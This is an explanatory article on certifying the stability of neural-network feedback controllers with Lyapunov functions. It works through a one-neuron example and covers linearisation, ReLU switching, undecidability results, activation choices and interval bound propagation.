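# Proving the stability of neural-network controllers with Lyapunov functions

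## What does it mean to prove that a neural-network controller is stable?

A neural-network controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a robot's joint, and computes the next input, such as a motor torque. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) traces control engineers' interest in such networks to at least the end of the 1980s and gives two reasons for it. A large enough network can approximate any continuous control law, and networks need little enough computation to run fast on embedded hardware. But training doesn't guarantee stability, and a network that balances a drone in every test may still crash it from some other starting state. A stability proof is a mathematical argument that the controlled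 system settles at the intended state from every starting state in a stated region. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the method in 1892.

Control theory calls the physical system the *plant* and describes it by a mathematical model. The *state* x is the list of numbers that, together with the input u, determines what the plant does next. In discrete time, where a computer acts at steps k = 0, 1, 2, …, the model is

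x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).

The controller is a function u = π(x). Plant and controller together, each feeding the other, form the *closed loop*:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) = g(x(k)).

In continuous time, the same loop is ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop stays in once it is there, so g(x) = x in discrete time. The formulas below use coordinates shifted so that the equilibrium of interest is at 0.

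Sometimes the controller receives only a camera image or a few sensor readings instead of the full state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by adding a second network that estimates the state and treating the estimation error as part of the state. The resulting system has a larger state but still has the form x(k+1) = g(x(k)), so the same theory applies.

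One small example will run through everything that follows. The plant is x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) + u(k), with a single number as its state. Left alone, it grows by 10 per cent at each step. The controller is u = −tanh(x), a network with one neuron, and the closed loop is

x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) − tanh(x(k)).

### Why simulation does not settle the matter

Running the closed loop from many starting states and checking whether each run converges can miss the states that fail. Suppose we test this way whether the example converges from every state with |x| ≤ 10. Runs from 1, 5 and 9 all go to zero. A run from exactly 10 has barely moved after 100 steps, when the state is 10.0006, but it reaches about 17.8 after 200 steps and then diverges to infinity. The example therefore doesn't converge from every state in the interval. However, the starting states that fail lie within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the two ends,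 so a million random starts would hit one with a probability of roughly 0.4 per cent. Even then, the simulation would have to run well past 100 steps to show the failure.

A sliver that thin would not worry engineers, but they cannot tell from the simulations how thin it is. Knowing that requires an argument about the states between the samples. Denser sampling soon becomes impractical, since a grid with only ten points per axis has ten billion points when the state has ten components.

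Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, hold that testing alone cannot supply the guarantees that safety-critical uses need. Yang and colleagues make the same point about controllers trained on sampled states, which do well in practice but lack a formal guarantee. Tedrake (2024) is somewhat more favorable to sampling in *Underactuated Robotics*, his MIT lecture notes. He writes that evaluating a stability condition at many points does work, and that assumptions about smoothness could extend the result beyond those points. That seems right, but the proof then depends on the smoothness bound.

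### The kinds of stability

"Stable" has several meanings, and they promise quite different things. In the definitions below ‖x‖ is the distance of the state from the equilibrium.

The weakest property is *stability* in Lyapunov's sense, which requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(k)‖ < ε at every later step. A small initial deviation therefore stays small, but it need not shrink to zero. For example, a frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable, yet after a slight push it keeps swinging slightly forever.

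An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough to it converges to it. The definition requires stability as well as convergence because in some systems every nearby trajectory converges to the equilibrium, but some first move far away, however close to it they start.

*Exponential stability* also requires the deviation to shrink at least as fast as a known geometric sequence. There must be constants c ≥ 1 and 0 < λ < 1 such that ‖x(k)‖ ≤ c λᵏ ‖x(0)‖ for all initial states near the equilibrium.

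Stability in Lyapunov's sense is a purely local property, since its definition concerns only small deviations. Asymptotic and exponential stability can hold either locally, near the equilibrium, or globally, from every state. Between these extremes, the most important question for a neural controller is how far from the equilibrium the system can start and still converge. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. Computing this region exactly is rarely possible, so a proof usually establishes convergence only on a subset of it, called a *certified region*.

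A *forward-invariant set* is a set of states that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves, though those trajectories need not converge. Yang and colleagues define the region of attraction as the largest invariant set whose states all converge, while Li and colleagues and Detailleur and colleagues define it as the set of all states that converge. *An alternative approach for stability analysis of discrete time nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves that the region of attraction is itself forward-invariant, because a convergent trajectory still converges after its first state is removed. The two definitions therefore give the same set in discrete time.

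Gusts, friction and sensor noise disturb real systems, and under a persistent disturbance the state usually cannot converge to a point. One of two weaker guarantees for this case is *ultimate boundedness*, which means that every trajectory from a given set of starting states enters a band around the target after a finite time and stays there.

*Input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, ties the width of the band to the size of the disturbance w. In the form that Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, uses, here with discrete steps,

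‖x(k)‖ ≤ max{ β(‖x(0)‖, k), ρ(sup ‖w‖) }.

The function β depends on the initial deviation and decays to zero with time, while ρ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows, not necessarily linearly, with the largest disturbance. The effect of the initial deviation therefore fades, and ρ bounds the deviation that remains. With w = 0, the definition reduces to asymptotic stability.

### Lyapunov's direct method

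All of these definitions concern trajectories over infinite time, which usually can't be written down for a non-linear system. Lyapunov's direct method makes it possible to prove stability without them. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) describes the method as the search for a "bowl-shaped" function V on the state space. If the value of V keeps dropping as the system moves, the state must slide towards the bottom of the bowl, whatever path it takes. The original model for V is mechanical energy. For a pendulum with damping coefficient b, Tedrake computes that the energy changes at the rate −b θ̇², where θ̇ is the angular speed, so it never increases. But any function with the right two properties can serve as V, even if it isn't an energy.

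In discrete time the theorem goes as follows. Let D be a region around the equilibrium, let g be continuous, and let V be a continuous function with

V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,

V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in D.

Then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If the second line holds only with ≤ in place of <, the equilibrium is still stable. The second line, the *decrease condition*, concerns a single step from each state. We can therefore prove a statement about infinite time by checking an inequality at each point of a region, without following trajectories.

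A stronger version asks V to fall by a fixed fraction κ, with 0 < κ < 1:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x).

Then V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x(0)). If V also lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖², as a positive quadratic function does, this bound implies exponential stability.

The useful result for a neural controller is the certified region, which comes from the *sublevel sets* of V, the sets of states where V is at most some value c. Let B be a closed, bounded region where the decrease condition holds, and let S be the set of states in B with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose that one step from any state in S lands in B. Then S is forward-invariant and lies in the region of attraction.

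The set S is invariant because if x is in S, then V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c and g(x) is in B, so g(x) is also in S.

To prove that the state converges to the equilibrium, we consider a trajectory in S. V(x(k)) never increases and is never negative, so it tends to some limit L ≥ 0. Suppose L > 0. The trajectory then stays among the states of S with V ≥ L, which form a closed and bounded set that does not contain the equilibrium. On that set the drop V(x) − V(g(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. V then falls by at least γ at every step and becomes negative once k exceeds c/γ, which is impossible. Hence L = 0, and since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state tends to it.

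The condition that the next state must land in B is easy to overlook. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018), which collects the discrete-time theorems with their proofs, takes a sublevel set inside a ball and concludes that trajectories stay in it because V does not rise. That argument is incomplete, because in discrete time a single step can jump over the edge of the ball to a place where V is small again. The theorem still holds, since continuity keeps the steps short near the equilibrium and trajectories cannot jump out of a small enough sublevel set. Continuity does not guarantee this for a large certified region, so there the condition has to be checked.

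A single step can take the state out of the region where the decrease condition was checked, even though V decreases. For example, suppose the state has two components and, within the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 2, the closed loop maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.9 x₂, −0.9 x₁), which rotates the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth. With V = x₁² + x₂², the decrease condition holds throughout the box. The state (0, 1.9) moves to (1.71, 0), and V falls from 3.61 to 2.92 as the condition requires, but the new state is outside the box, where nobody has checked the condition and the trajectory may diverge.

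The cautious remedy is to use only sublevel sets that lie wholly inside the checked region. If V keeps rising outwards, as x₁² + x₂² does, this also rules out the jump. But it can exclude much of the region, as Yang and colleagues show with the two-dimensional loop x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k), V = x₁² + x₂², and the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Every state in the square moves straight towards the centre, so the whole square is forward-invariant and every trajectory starting in it converges. The largest sublevel set that fits inside the square is a disc covering only 79 per cent of its area. Yang and colleagues therefore use the part of a sublevel set that lies inside the checked region, and check separately that the next state stays in that region.

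In continuous time V must be differentiable, and the decrease condition becomes

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in D,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The proof is the same in spirit, but trajectories are now unbroken curves and cannot jump. To leave a bounded sublevel set inside the checked region, a trajectory would have to cross its rim with V rising, and V falls there. Where the box cuts the sublevel set off, Li and colleagues require in addition that the motion at the faces of the box never points outwards.

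The continuous-time theorem of Li and colleagues also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, partly because it is hard to prove that a neural-network V is positive there. The theorem requires V̇ ≤ −κV only where V lies between c₁ and c₂. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the set V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. Li and colleagues say that this "essentially" certifies a region of attraction, since c₁ is small in practice. Strictly, it proves ultimate boundedness, and proving convergence to the equilibrium requires a further argument about what happens inside the set V ≤ c₁.

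The same argument also handles disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can add at most d to V in one step, so that V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x(k)) + d. If d/κ ≤ c, a state with V ≤ c has V ≤ (1 − κ)c + d ≤ c at the next step, so the sublevel set remains forward-invariant for every admissible disturbance, again provided that the next state stays in the box. Li and colleagues state a theorem of this form. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x(0)) + d/κ. The first term decays to zero, so V converges to the band 0 ≤ V ≤ d/κ.

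LaSalle's theorem applies when V never increases but sometimes stops decreasing for a moment. The energy of a damped pendulum does this at the top of each swing, where the speed is momentarily zero. Under the theorem, a trajectory that stays in a bounded region tends to the largest invariant set where V's rate of change is zero. For the pendulum, that set contains only its rest positions, because it cannot stay at zero speed anywhere else.

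Bof and colleagues prove the other fact, which is a converse. If an equilibrium is exponentially stable and g is continuously differentiable, a Lyapunov function exists near it. They build one by summing the squared norms of the first N states of the trajectory from x. After one step, the sum loses its first term and gains a new last term, which is smaller when N is large, so the sum decreases. When these conditions hold, a search that finds no V near the equilibrium has therefore missed one that exists. The construction is little help in practice because it requires the trajectories that the method was meant to avoid, so finding a usable V for a neural controller is a separate problem.

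### The running example, worked by hand

Take V(x) = x² for the loop x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) − tanh(x(k)). It is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere. V falls when |1.1x − tanh(x)| < |x|. For positive x the quantity 1.1x − tanh(x) is itself positive, because tanh(x) < x, so the condition is 1.1x − tanh(x) < x, or

tanh(x) > 0.1 x.

Negative x gives the mirror image, and altogether V falls exactly when tanh|x| > 0.1|x|.

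At each step, the plant's own growth adds 0.1|x| to the state's magnitude and the controller subtracts tanh|x|. Since tanh|x| is always below 1, the controller can't offset the growth once |x| reaches 10. The two effects cancel when |x| = 10 tanh|x|, whose positive solution is x̄ ≈ 9.99999996, so x̄ and −x̄ are equilibria in addition to the origin. Beyond them, each step moves the state further from the origin.

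Every sublevel set x² ≤ c with c < x̄² lies inside the region where V falls, and every step from it lands closer to zero. The theorem applies to all of these sets, and together they fill the open interval from −x̄ to x̄. States outside this interval do not converge to 0, so it is exactly the region of attraction, and V = x² certifies all of it. Tedrake's notes give a similar example, ẋ = −x + x³ with V = ½x². Its derivative V̇ = −x² + x⁴ is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, and the region of attraction is again the interval between two unstable equilibria, at ±1.

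We can expect such a perfect fit only in one dimension. Even here, if V must fall by at least 10 per cent at every step (κ = 0.1), the condition holds only up to |x| ≈ 6.6. The speed of convergence also varies greatly with the state. From 3 the state goes to 2.30, 1.56, 0.80, 0.21 and 0.025, and near zero each step divides it by about ten. From 9.99 it takes about seventy steps just to get down to 2.

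A certificate must cover only states where the decrease has been verified. For example, an engineer might verify the decrease for |x| ≤ 9 but declare the sublevel set x² ≤ 144 safe. That set includes x = 11, from which the state moves to 11.1, then 11.21, and never comes back.

With a disturbance w added at each step, the set |x| ≤ 1.8 remains forward-invariant as long as |w| ≤ 0.76, because at its edge the controller's pull exceeds the plant's growth by 0.767. A constant disturbance of 0.77 is more than the controller can offset at any positive state, so a state starting at the origin grows without bound. The loop therefore has an input-to-state stability guarantee only when the initial state and the disturbance are both limited in size.

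### The network written out

A practical controller has many neurons in several layers. In a *feed-forward* network the signal passes through them in order, with no loops. Write a₀ = x for the input. Layer i, for i = 1 to ℓ, computes

zᵢ = Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ (the pre-activations),

aᵢ = φ(zᵢ) (the activations),

and the controller's output is u = Wₗ₊₁ aₗ + bₗ₊₁ (with ℓ written as l in the subscripts). Training sets the weight matrices Wᵢ and the bias vectors bᵢ. The *activation function* φ acts on each component separately. Common choices are tanh and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The running example has one layer with one neuron: z₁ = x, a₁ = tanh(z₁) and u = −a₁.

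A trained network rarely outputs the exact control input needed to hold the plant at its target state, so the target is usually not an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues ensure that it is one by subtracting the network's output at the target state from its output at the current state, then adding the control input that the target requires.

With two layers of neurons, the decrease condition for a quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, says that

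V( f(x, W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃) ) < V(x)

at every x ≠ 0 in the region. In the scalar example it was enough to compare one tanh with one straight line. Here each activation function sits inside the next, the state has several components, and the comparison no longer separates into pieces that one can solve by hand. The difficulty is not only one of size: as Detailleur and colleagues note, deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

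## Why do non-linear activations defeat the standard stability tests?

If both the plant and the controller are linear, two short calculations settle stability completely. Let the plant be x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and the controller u = Kx. The closed loop is then x(k+1) = Mx(k) with M = A + BK, and it converges to 0 from every state exactly when every eigenvalue of M has magnitude below 1. The alternative is to choose a positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity, and solve the *Lyapunov equation*

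MᵀPM − P = −Q

for P. This is only a set of linear equations in the entries of P. If a positive definite solution exists, V(x) = xᵀPx falls by xᵀQx at every step, from every state. If none exists, the loop is not asymptotically stable. Suppose the running example used u = −x. The loop would be x(k+1) = 0.1 x(k), and with Q = 1 the equation 0.01P − P = −1 gives P ≈ 1.01.

The results of these tests hold for every starting state because doubling the starting state of a linear system doubles every later state, so the system behaves the same way far from the equilibrium as near it. An activation function such as tanh does not scale this way, since tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x). With u = −tanh(x), the running example converges when it starts at x = 5 but diverges when it starts at x = 10.

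### Linearisation at the equilibrium

Lyapunov's *indirect method* applies the linear test to the closed loop's linear approximation at the equilibrium. M is now the matrix of partial derivatives of g at the equilibrium. If all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, the equilibrium is exponentially stable, and if any has magnitude above 1, it is unstable. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. In continuous time, exponential stability requires all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts.

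M depends on the network through the network's own derivative, which the chain rule gives as

∂π/∂x = Wₗ₊₁ Dₗ Wₗ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes φ′(zᵢ) of layer i's activation functions at the equilibrium. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh²(z). Markolf and Stursberg (2021), in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks*, applied this to three plants with two-dimensional states, each controlled by a tanh network with 30 hidden neurons. The first plant is ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = u, and its closed-loop derivative matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (−1.742, −2.285). The second row is simply the slope of the network in each direction. Both eigenvalues have real part −1.143, so the origin is exponentially stable.

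The calculation doesn't show how far that stability extends. In the running example, the slope of the loop at zero is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, well below 1, yet stability fails near 10. The controllers u = −tanh(sx)/s, with s positive, all have slope −1 at zero, so the linearised loop is x(k+1) = 0.1 x(k) for every s. But the region of attraction ends at about ±10/s, which is ±1000 for s = 0.01 and ±0.1 for s = 100.

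Markolf and Stursberg therefore use the linearisation only to obtain a candidate V, from the continuous-time Lyapunov equation. They then check where V̇ is negative using interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For numerical reasons, this check fails very close to the origin, so they prove ultimate boundedness, meaning that trajectories starting in a larger invariant set enter a small one around the origin and stay there. The eigenvalues guarantee convergence to the origin from some neighbourhood of it, but that neighbourhood may be smaller than the small set.

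The method also requires the derivative to exist at the equilibrium. A ReLU network may have no derivative there if a neuron's pre-activation is zero, because ReLU has a kink at zero. If the controller in the running example were u = −ReLU(x), the loop would have slope 0.1 to the right of zero and 1.1 to the left, so positive states would converge while negative ones would diverge.

ReLU is easier to handle than tanh when no neuron has its kink at the equilibrium, because the network is then exactly affine in a neighbourhood of that point. If the plant is also linear, the linearization matches the closed-loop system exactly in that neighbourhood, and any sublevel set of xᵀPx that fits inside it is a certified region of attraction. This region is usually small because it cannot extend past the nearest kink.

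### Biases move the equilibrium

All of this presupposes that the target is an equilibrium, and with biases in the network it usually isn't. For a linear plant, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the two conditions that an equilibrium x\* with input u\* must satisfy:

x\* = Ax\* + Bu\* and u\* = π(x\*).

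The plant must stay put under the input u\*, and the network must output that input at x\*.

Suppose the network in the running example has an output bias of 0.09, so that u = −tanh(x) + 0.09. The equilibrium moves from 0 to about 0.10, and the region of attraction moves from roughly (−10, 10) to roughly (−10.9, 9.1). The loop is still stable, but around the wrong point, and V = x² no longer works as a Lyapunov function because it is zero at x = 0, which is no longer an equilibrium. With a bias above 0.767, the loop would have no stable equilibrium.

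Dropping every bias would make a tanh or ReLU network output zero when its input is zero, but it is a poor fix for ReLU because it puts the kink of every first-layer neuron at the equilibrium. Designers more often keep the biases and correct the output. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the target, as described above. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) does the same, then clips the result to the actuator's limits. Clipping last keeps the corrected control input within the limits, and it does not change the equilibrium input if that is already within them.

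Markolf and Stursberg instead adjust only the output layer's bias, which they changed from 1.5865 to 1.5860 for their first plant. Detailleur and colleagues look for the smallest change to the output layer's weights and biases that makes the output at the origin zero. Yin and colleagues leave the network as it is, compute the value of every neuron at the actual equilibrium, and centre the analysis there. This is the most faithful choice if the network is already in use and a slight error in the resting state does no harm. A designer who does change the network has to prove stability for the changed version.

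### Linear pieces and switching between them

With a ReLU network one might hope to avoid linearisation by going through the linear pieces one by one. Each neuron is either active, passing its pre-activation on, or inactive, giving zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear map plus a constant, and with a linear plant the closed loop on that piece of the state space is

x(k+1) = Mᵢ x(k) + mᵢ.

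The first of two difficulties is the number of linear pieces a ReLU network can have. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and although most may be impossible, the number that can occur can still grow exponentially with depth. For example, two ReLUs can compute the tent-shaped function T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval [0, 1]. Applying T ten times in a row, with one layer for each, takes 20 neurons and gives 1,024 linear pieces on that interval.

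The other difficulty remains even if there are only two pieces. Take the matrices

M₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

M₁ and M₂ each have only the eigenvalue 0, and a system that uses either one alone reaches the origin within two steps. But M₁M₂ has the eigenvalue 4, and a system that alternates between them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), and keeps moving away from the origin. This example shows that switching between stable systems can cause instability. It is not itself a continuous ReLU network, because neighbouring pieces of a continuous map must agree along their whole common border and these two matrices agree only at the origin.

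The same thing can happen in a continuous loop with a single neuron. Let the plant be z(k+1) = −0.3 z(k) − 0.9 z(k−1) + u(k), whose state is the last two values of z, and let the controller be u = −1.3 ReLU(z). The loop has coefficients −0.3 and −0.9 when z is negative, and −1.6 and −0.9 when z is positive. In both cases the eigenvalues have magnitude √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so each piece is stable, and so is the plant without the controller. Yet from z(−1) = 0 and z(0) = 1 the sequence runs 1, −1.6, −0.42, 1.57, −2.13, −0.77, 2.15, and keeps growing, by a factor that approaches about 1.26 every three steps. Starting closer to the equilibrium doesn't help, because both pieces meet there and the same trajectory, scaled down, grows at the same rate.

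A Lyapunov function V rules out this behaviour because the same V falls at every state, whichever piece the next state lands in. For pieces with no constant term, it is enough to find a single P with MᵢᵀPMᵢ − P negative definite for every i. This condition is stricter than stability requires, because it makes V fall under every order of switching, including orders that the loop never produces.

### Undecidability and NP-completeness

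Perhaps a cleverer test could follow the switching exactly and give a correct yes or no for every ReLU network. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved that none can. Their systems have the form

x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k)),

where A is a square matrix of rational numbers and σ clips each component to the interval from −1 to 1. The theorem states that no algorithm can take an arbitrary A of this kind and always determine correctly whether the system is globally asymptotically stable. The same holds for three related properties: whether every trajectory converges to 0, whether every trajectory reaches 0 exactly, and whether all trajectories reach 0 within some common number of steps. The proof builds saturated linear systems that simulate Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. It then uses a result that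 Hooper published in 1966: no algorithm can determine whether a given Turing machine halts from every configuration.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, carried the theorem over to neural controllers with one identity:

σ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute σ(Ax) exactly. Global asymptotic stability is therefore undecidable for linear plants controlled by ReLU networks with rational weights. In Korda's construction, the plant has no dynamics of its own and its next state is the network's output, so all of the difficulty comes from the network.

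Blondel and colleagues show that the problem stays undecidable even if A is nilpotent, which means that some power of A is zero. Every eigenvalue of the linearisation is then zero, so even the most favourable linearisation does not settle whether the system is globally stable. Searching for cycles is not enough either, because some of these systems are not globally stable even though their only periodic trajectory is the equilibrium.

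The theorem rules out only a single procedure that decides global stability for every system in the class. Local asymptotic stability of a saturated system remains decidable, because σ has no effect near the origin and the eigenvalues of A determine stability there. Global stability is also decidable if A is symmetric. For any A, a procedure can eventually confirm stability if the system is globally stable. It checks the eigenvalues of A, then computes the set that the cube of states between −1 and 1 maps to after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when that set lies strictly inside the cube. From then on no component saturates, so the linear test applies. If the system is unstable, the procedure runs forever, and no computable time limit distinguishes an unstable system from a stable one that takes long to confirm.

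Low dimension can also make the question easy. For a continuous loop with one state and g(0) = 0, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, proved that global asymptotic stability is equivalent to two inequalities for every x > 0,

g(x) < x and g(g(x)) < x,

together with their mirror images for x < 0. The second inequality catches overshoot: g(x) = −2x satisfies the first and diverges. The running example fails the first at x = 11, which it moves to 11.1. The theorem also holds on a closed interval that the loop maps into itself, and on [−9, 9] the example passes. In three dimensions the question is already undecidable for continuous piecewise linear maps (with constants allowed), and for two dimensions the 2001 paper left it open.

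A different hardness result applies once we stop following trajectories and ask only about a single pass through the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered a ReLU network together with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and proved that deciding whether some input satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it. It is as hard as anything in NP because ReLUs can encode logic. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

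1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Enough such neurons express any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical clauses.

An NP-complete problem, unlike an undecidable one, can be solved by an algorithm that always finishes, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. The simplest method tries each ReLU as active and as inactive, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this case splitting as one reason why the general-purpose approach does not scale to large networks. Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex algorithm, which postpones the splitting and often avoids it, to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting on every ReLU could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases.

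The decrease condition can take this single-pass form if the plant, the controller and V are all piecewise linear, because checking whether V fails to decrease anywhere is then a question about the inputs and outputs of one larger ReLU network. Wang and colleagues answer it with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables, here one per ReLU, must be 0 or 1. Solving the program either finds the largest violation of the decrease condition in a bounded region or shows that there is none. The region must be bounded because the encoding needs limits on every pre-activation.

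The check is decidable because V is fixed and the inequality concerns only one step. A bounded region alone would not be enough, since a saturated system is confined to a cube after its first step and its stability is still undecidable. If the check fails, that V is ruled out, but the system may still be stable.

Korda's own method has the same limitation. It searches for a polynomial V with semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, and larger programs let it search more functions. The loop is stable if a program has a solution, but a program without one proves nothing, and by the undecidability theorem there is no computable bound on how large a program one would have to try. Korda nevertheless reports results for systems with up to 50 states and for networks with several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers, which suggests that worst-case theorems are a poor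 guide to the networks engineers build.

### How the choice of activation function affects the analysis

The activation function largely determines which of these methods can be used. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a is a constant between 0 and 1.

| Function | Output | Monotone | Slopes | Form | Helps | Hinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | bounded, −1 to 1 | yes | above 0, up to 1 | smooth | linearisation, output limits | exact description by polynomials |
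| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | bounded, 0 to 1 | yes | above 0, up to 0.25 | smooth | linearisation, output limits | as tanh; also outputs 0.5 at zero |
| ReLU, max(0, z) | no upper limit | yes, flat below 0 | 0 or 1 | piecewise linear | exact checks by cases | linearisation at a kink |
| Leaky ReLU, max(az, z) | unbounded | yes | a or 1 | piecewise linear | exact checks by cases | linearisation at a kink, output limits |
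| GELU, z·Φ(z) | about −0.17 upwards | no | about −0.13 to 1.13 | smooth | linearisation | bounds from end points, exact description |
| sin(z) | bounded, −1 to 1 | no | −1 to 1 | smooth | linearisation, output limits | bounds from end points, exact description |

Layers with monotone activations are simple to bound because a monotone function's range on an interval follows from its values at the two end points. For sine or GELU, one must also check for turning points inside the interval. A non-monotone activation can also harm the closed loop itself. If we replace tanh with sine in the running example, the slope at zero is still 0.1, but the region of attraction shrinks from about ±10 to about ±2.85. States that start between 2.85 and 8.42 now converge to a second stable equilibrium at 7.07, which cannot be detected from the linearisation at zero.

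An activation function's largest slope limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input beyond what its weights do. This slope is at most 1 for tanh and ReLU, and at most 1.13 for GELU. Over ten layers, this difference makes a worst-case estimate of the network's amplification more than three times as large for GELU as for tanh or ReLU with the same weights. Where slopes are at or near zero, the controller stops responding to the state, so an unstable plant effectively runs without feedback.

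Bounded outputs keep a controller within the limits of a motor or valve, but they make global stability impossible for some plants. Detailleur and colleagues give an example in which one component of the state grows by 5 per cent at each step, while the input can change it by at most 0.1. Once that component reaches 2 in magnitude, no controller can bring it below 2. Stability of such a plant can be certified only within a limited region, so the question is how large that region can be.

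Polynomials can also describe piecewise linear functions exactly. The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 all hold exactly when y = ReLU(z), so Korda's method can work with the true network. No such description exists for tanh or the sigmoid, so the analyst must enclose the curve in a larger set, for instance between two lines. V must then fall for every value in that set, including values that the network never produces. To avoid this, Detailleur and colleagues change the network, using activation functions they designed to closely resemble tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) but satisfy polynomial equations. With these they proved global asymptotic stability for a simulated mass on a spring with a non-linear damper and a limited input.

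## How are the values inside the network bounded?

Enclosing tanh between two lines is useful only if the lines stay close to the curve, which depends on the range of the neuron's pre-activation. For pre-activations between 0.9 and 1.1, tanh stays within 0.004 of the straight line joining its end points. Between −3 and 3, the gap reaches 0.44. ReLU is exactly linear if the interval lies entirely on one side of zero. Otherwise, the neuron may be active or inactive.

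Nearly every stability proof begins by computing an interval for each neuron that contains its pre-activation for every state in the region. For example, Yin and colleagues choose intervals for the first layer, use them to compute the intervals for all later layers, and then require the certified region to lie where the first-layer intervals hold. Overly wide intervals don't make a proof invalid, but they can make it impossible to prove stability even when it holds.

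### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is *interval bound propagation*, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Suppose each component of aᵢ₋₁ lies in a known interval, and collect the centres of these intervals in a vector c and their radii (half-widths) in a vector r. The pre-activations zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ then lie in intervals with

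centre c′ = Wᵢc + bᵢ and radius r′ = |Wᵢ| r,

where |Wᵢ| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. For a monotone φ such as tanh or ReLU, the activations lie between φ(c′ − r′) and φ(c′ + r′). These become the input intervals for the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

For a single layer, these intervals are as narrow as possible, because each neuron reaches both ends of its interval at corners of the input box. But different neurons reach their extremes at different corners, and the next layer's calculation treats the extremes as if they could all occur at once.

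A network with two neurons is enough to show the effect. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let the output be

ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1).

Neither pre-activation is ever negative, so the output is (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 for every x. Interval propagation gives [1, 3] for the first neuron and [0, 2] for the second. Subtracting these intervals gives [1 − 2, 3 − 0] = [−1, 3] for the output. The value −1 would require x = −1 in the first neuron and x = 1 in the second.

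This looseness multiplies from layer to layer. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and eight layers of two ReLUs. Each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and its biases centre both pre-activations at 20, which keeps every ReLU active. Eight rotations make a full turn, so the network returns its input shifted by 20, and each output lies between 19 and 21. However, every entry of a 45-degree rotation matrix has absolute value 1/√2, so each layer multiplies the computed radii by 2/√2 = √2. After eight layers the radii are (√2)⁸ = 16 times larger, and the computed range of each output is [4, 36].

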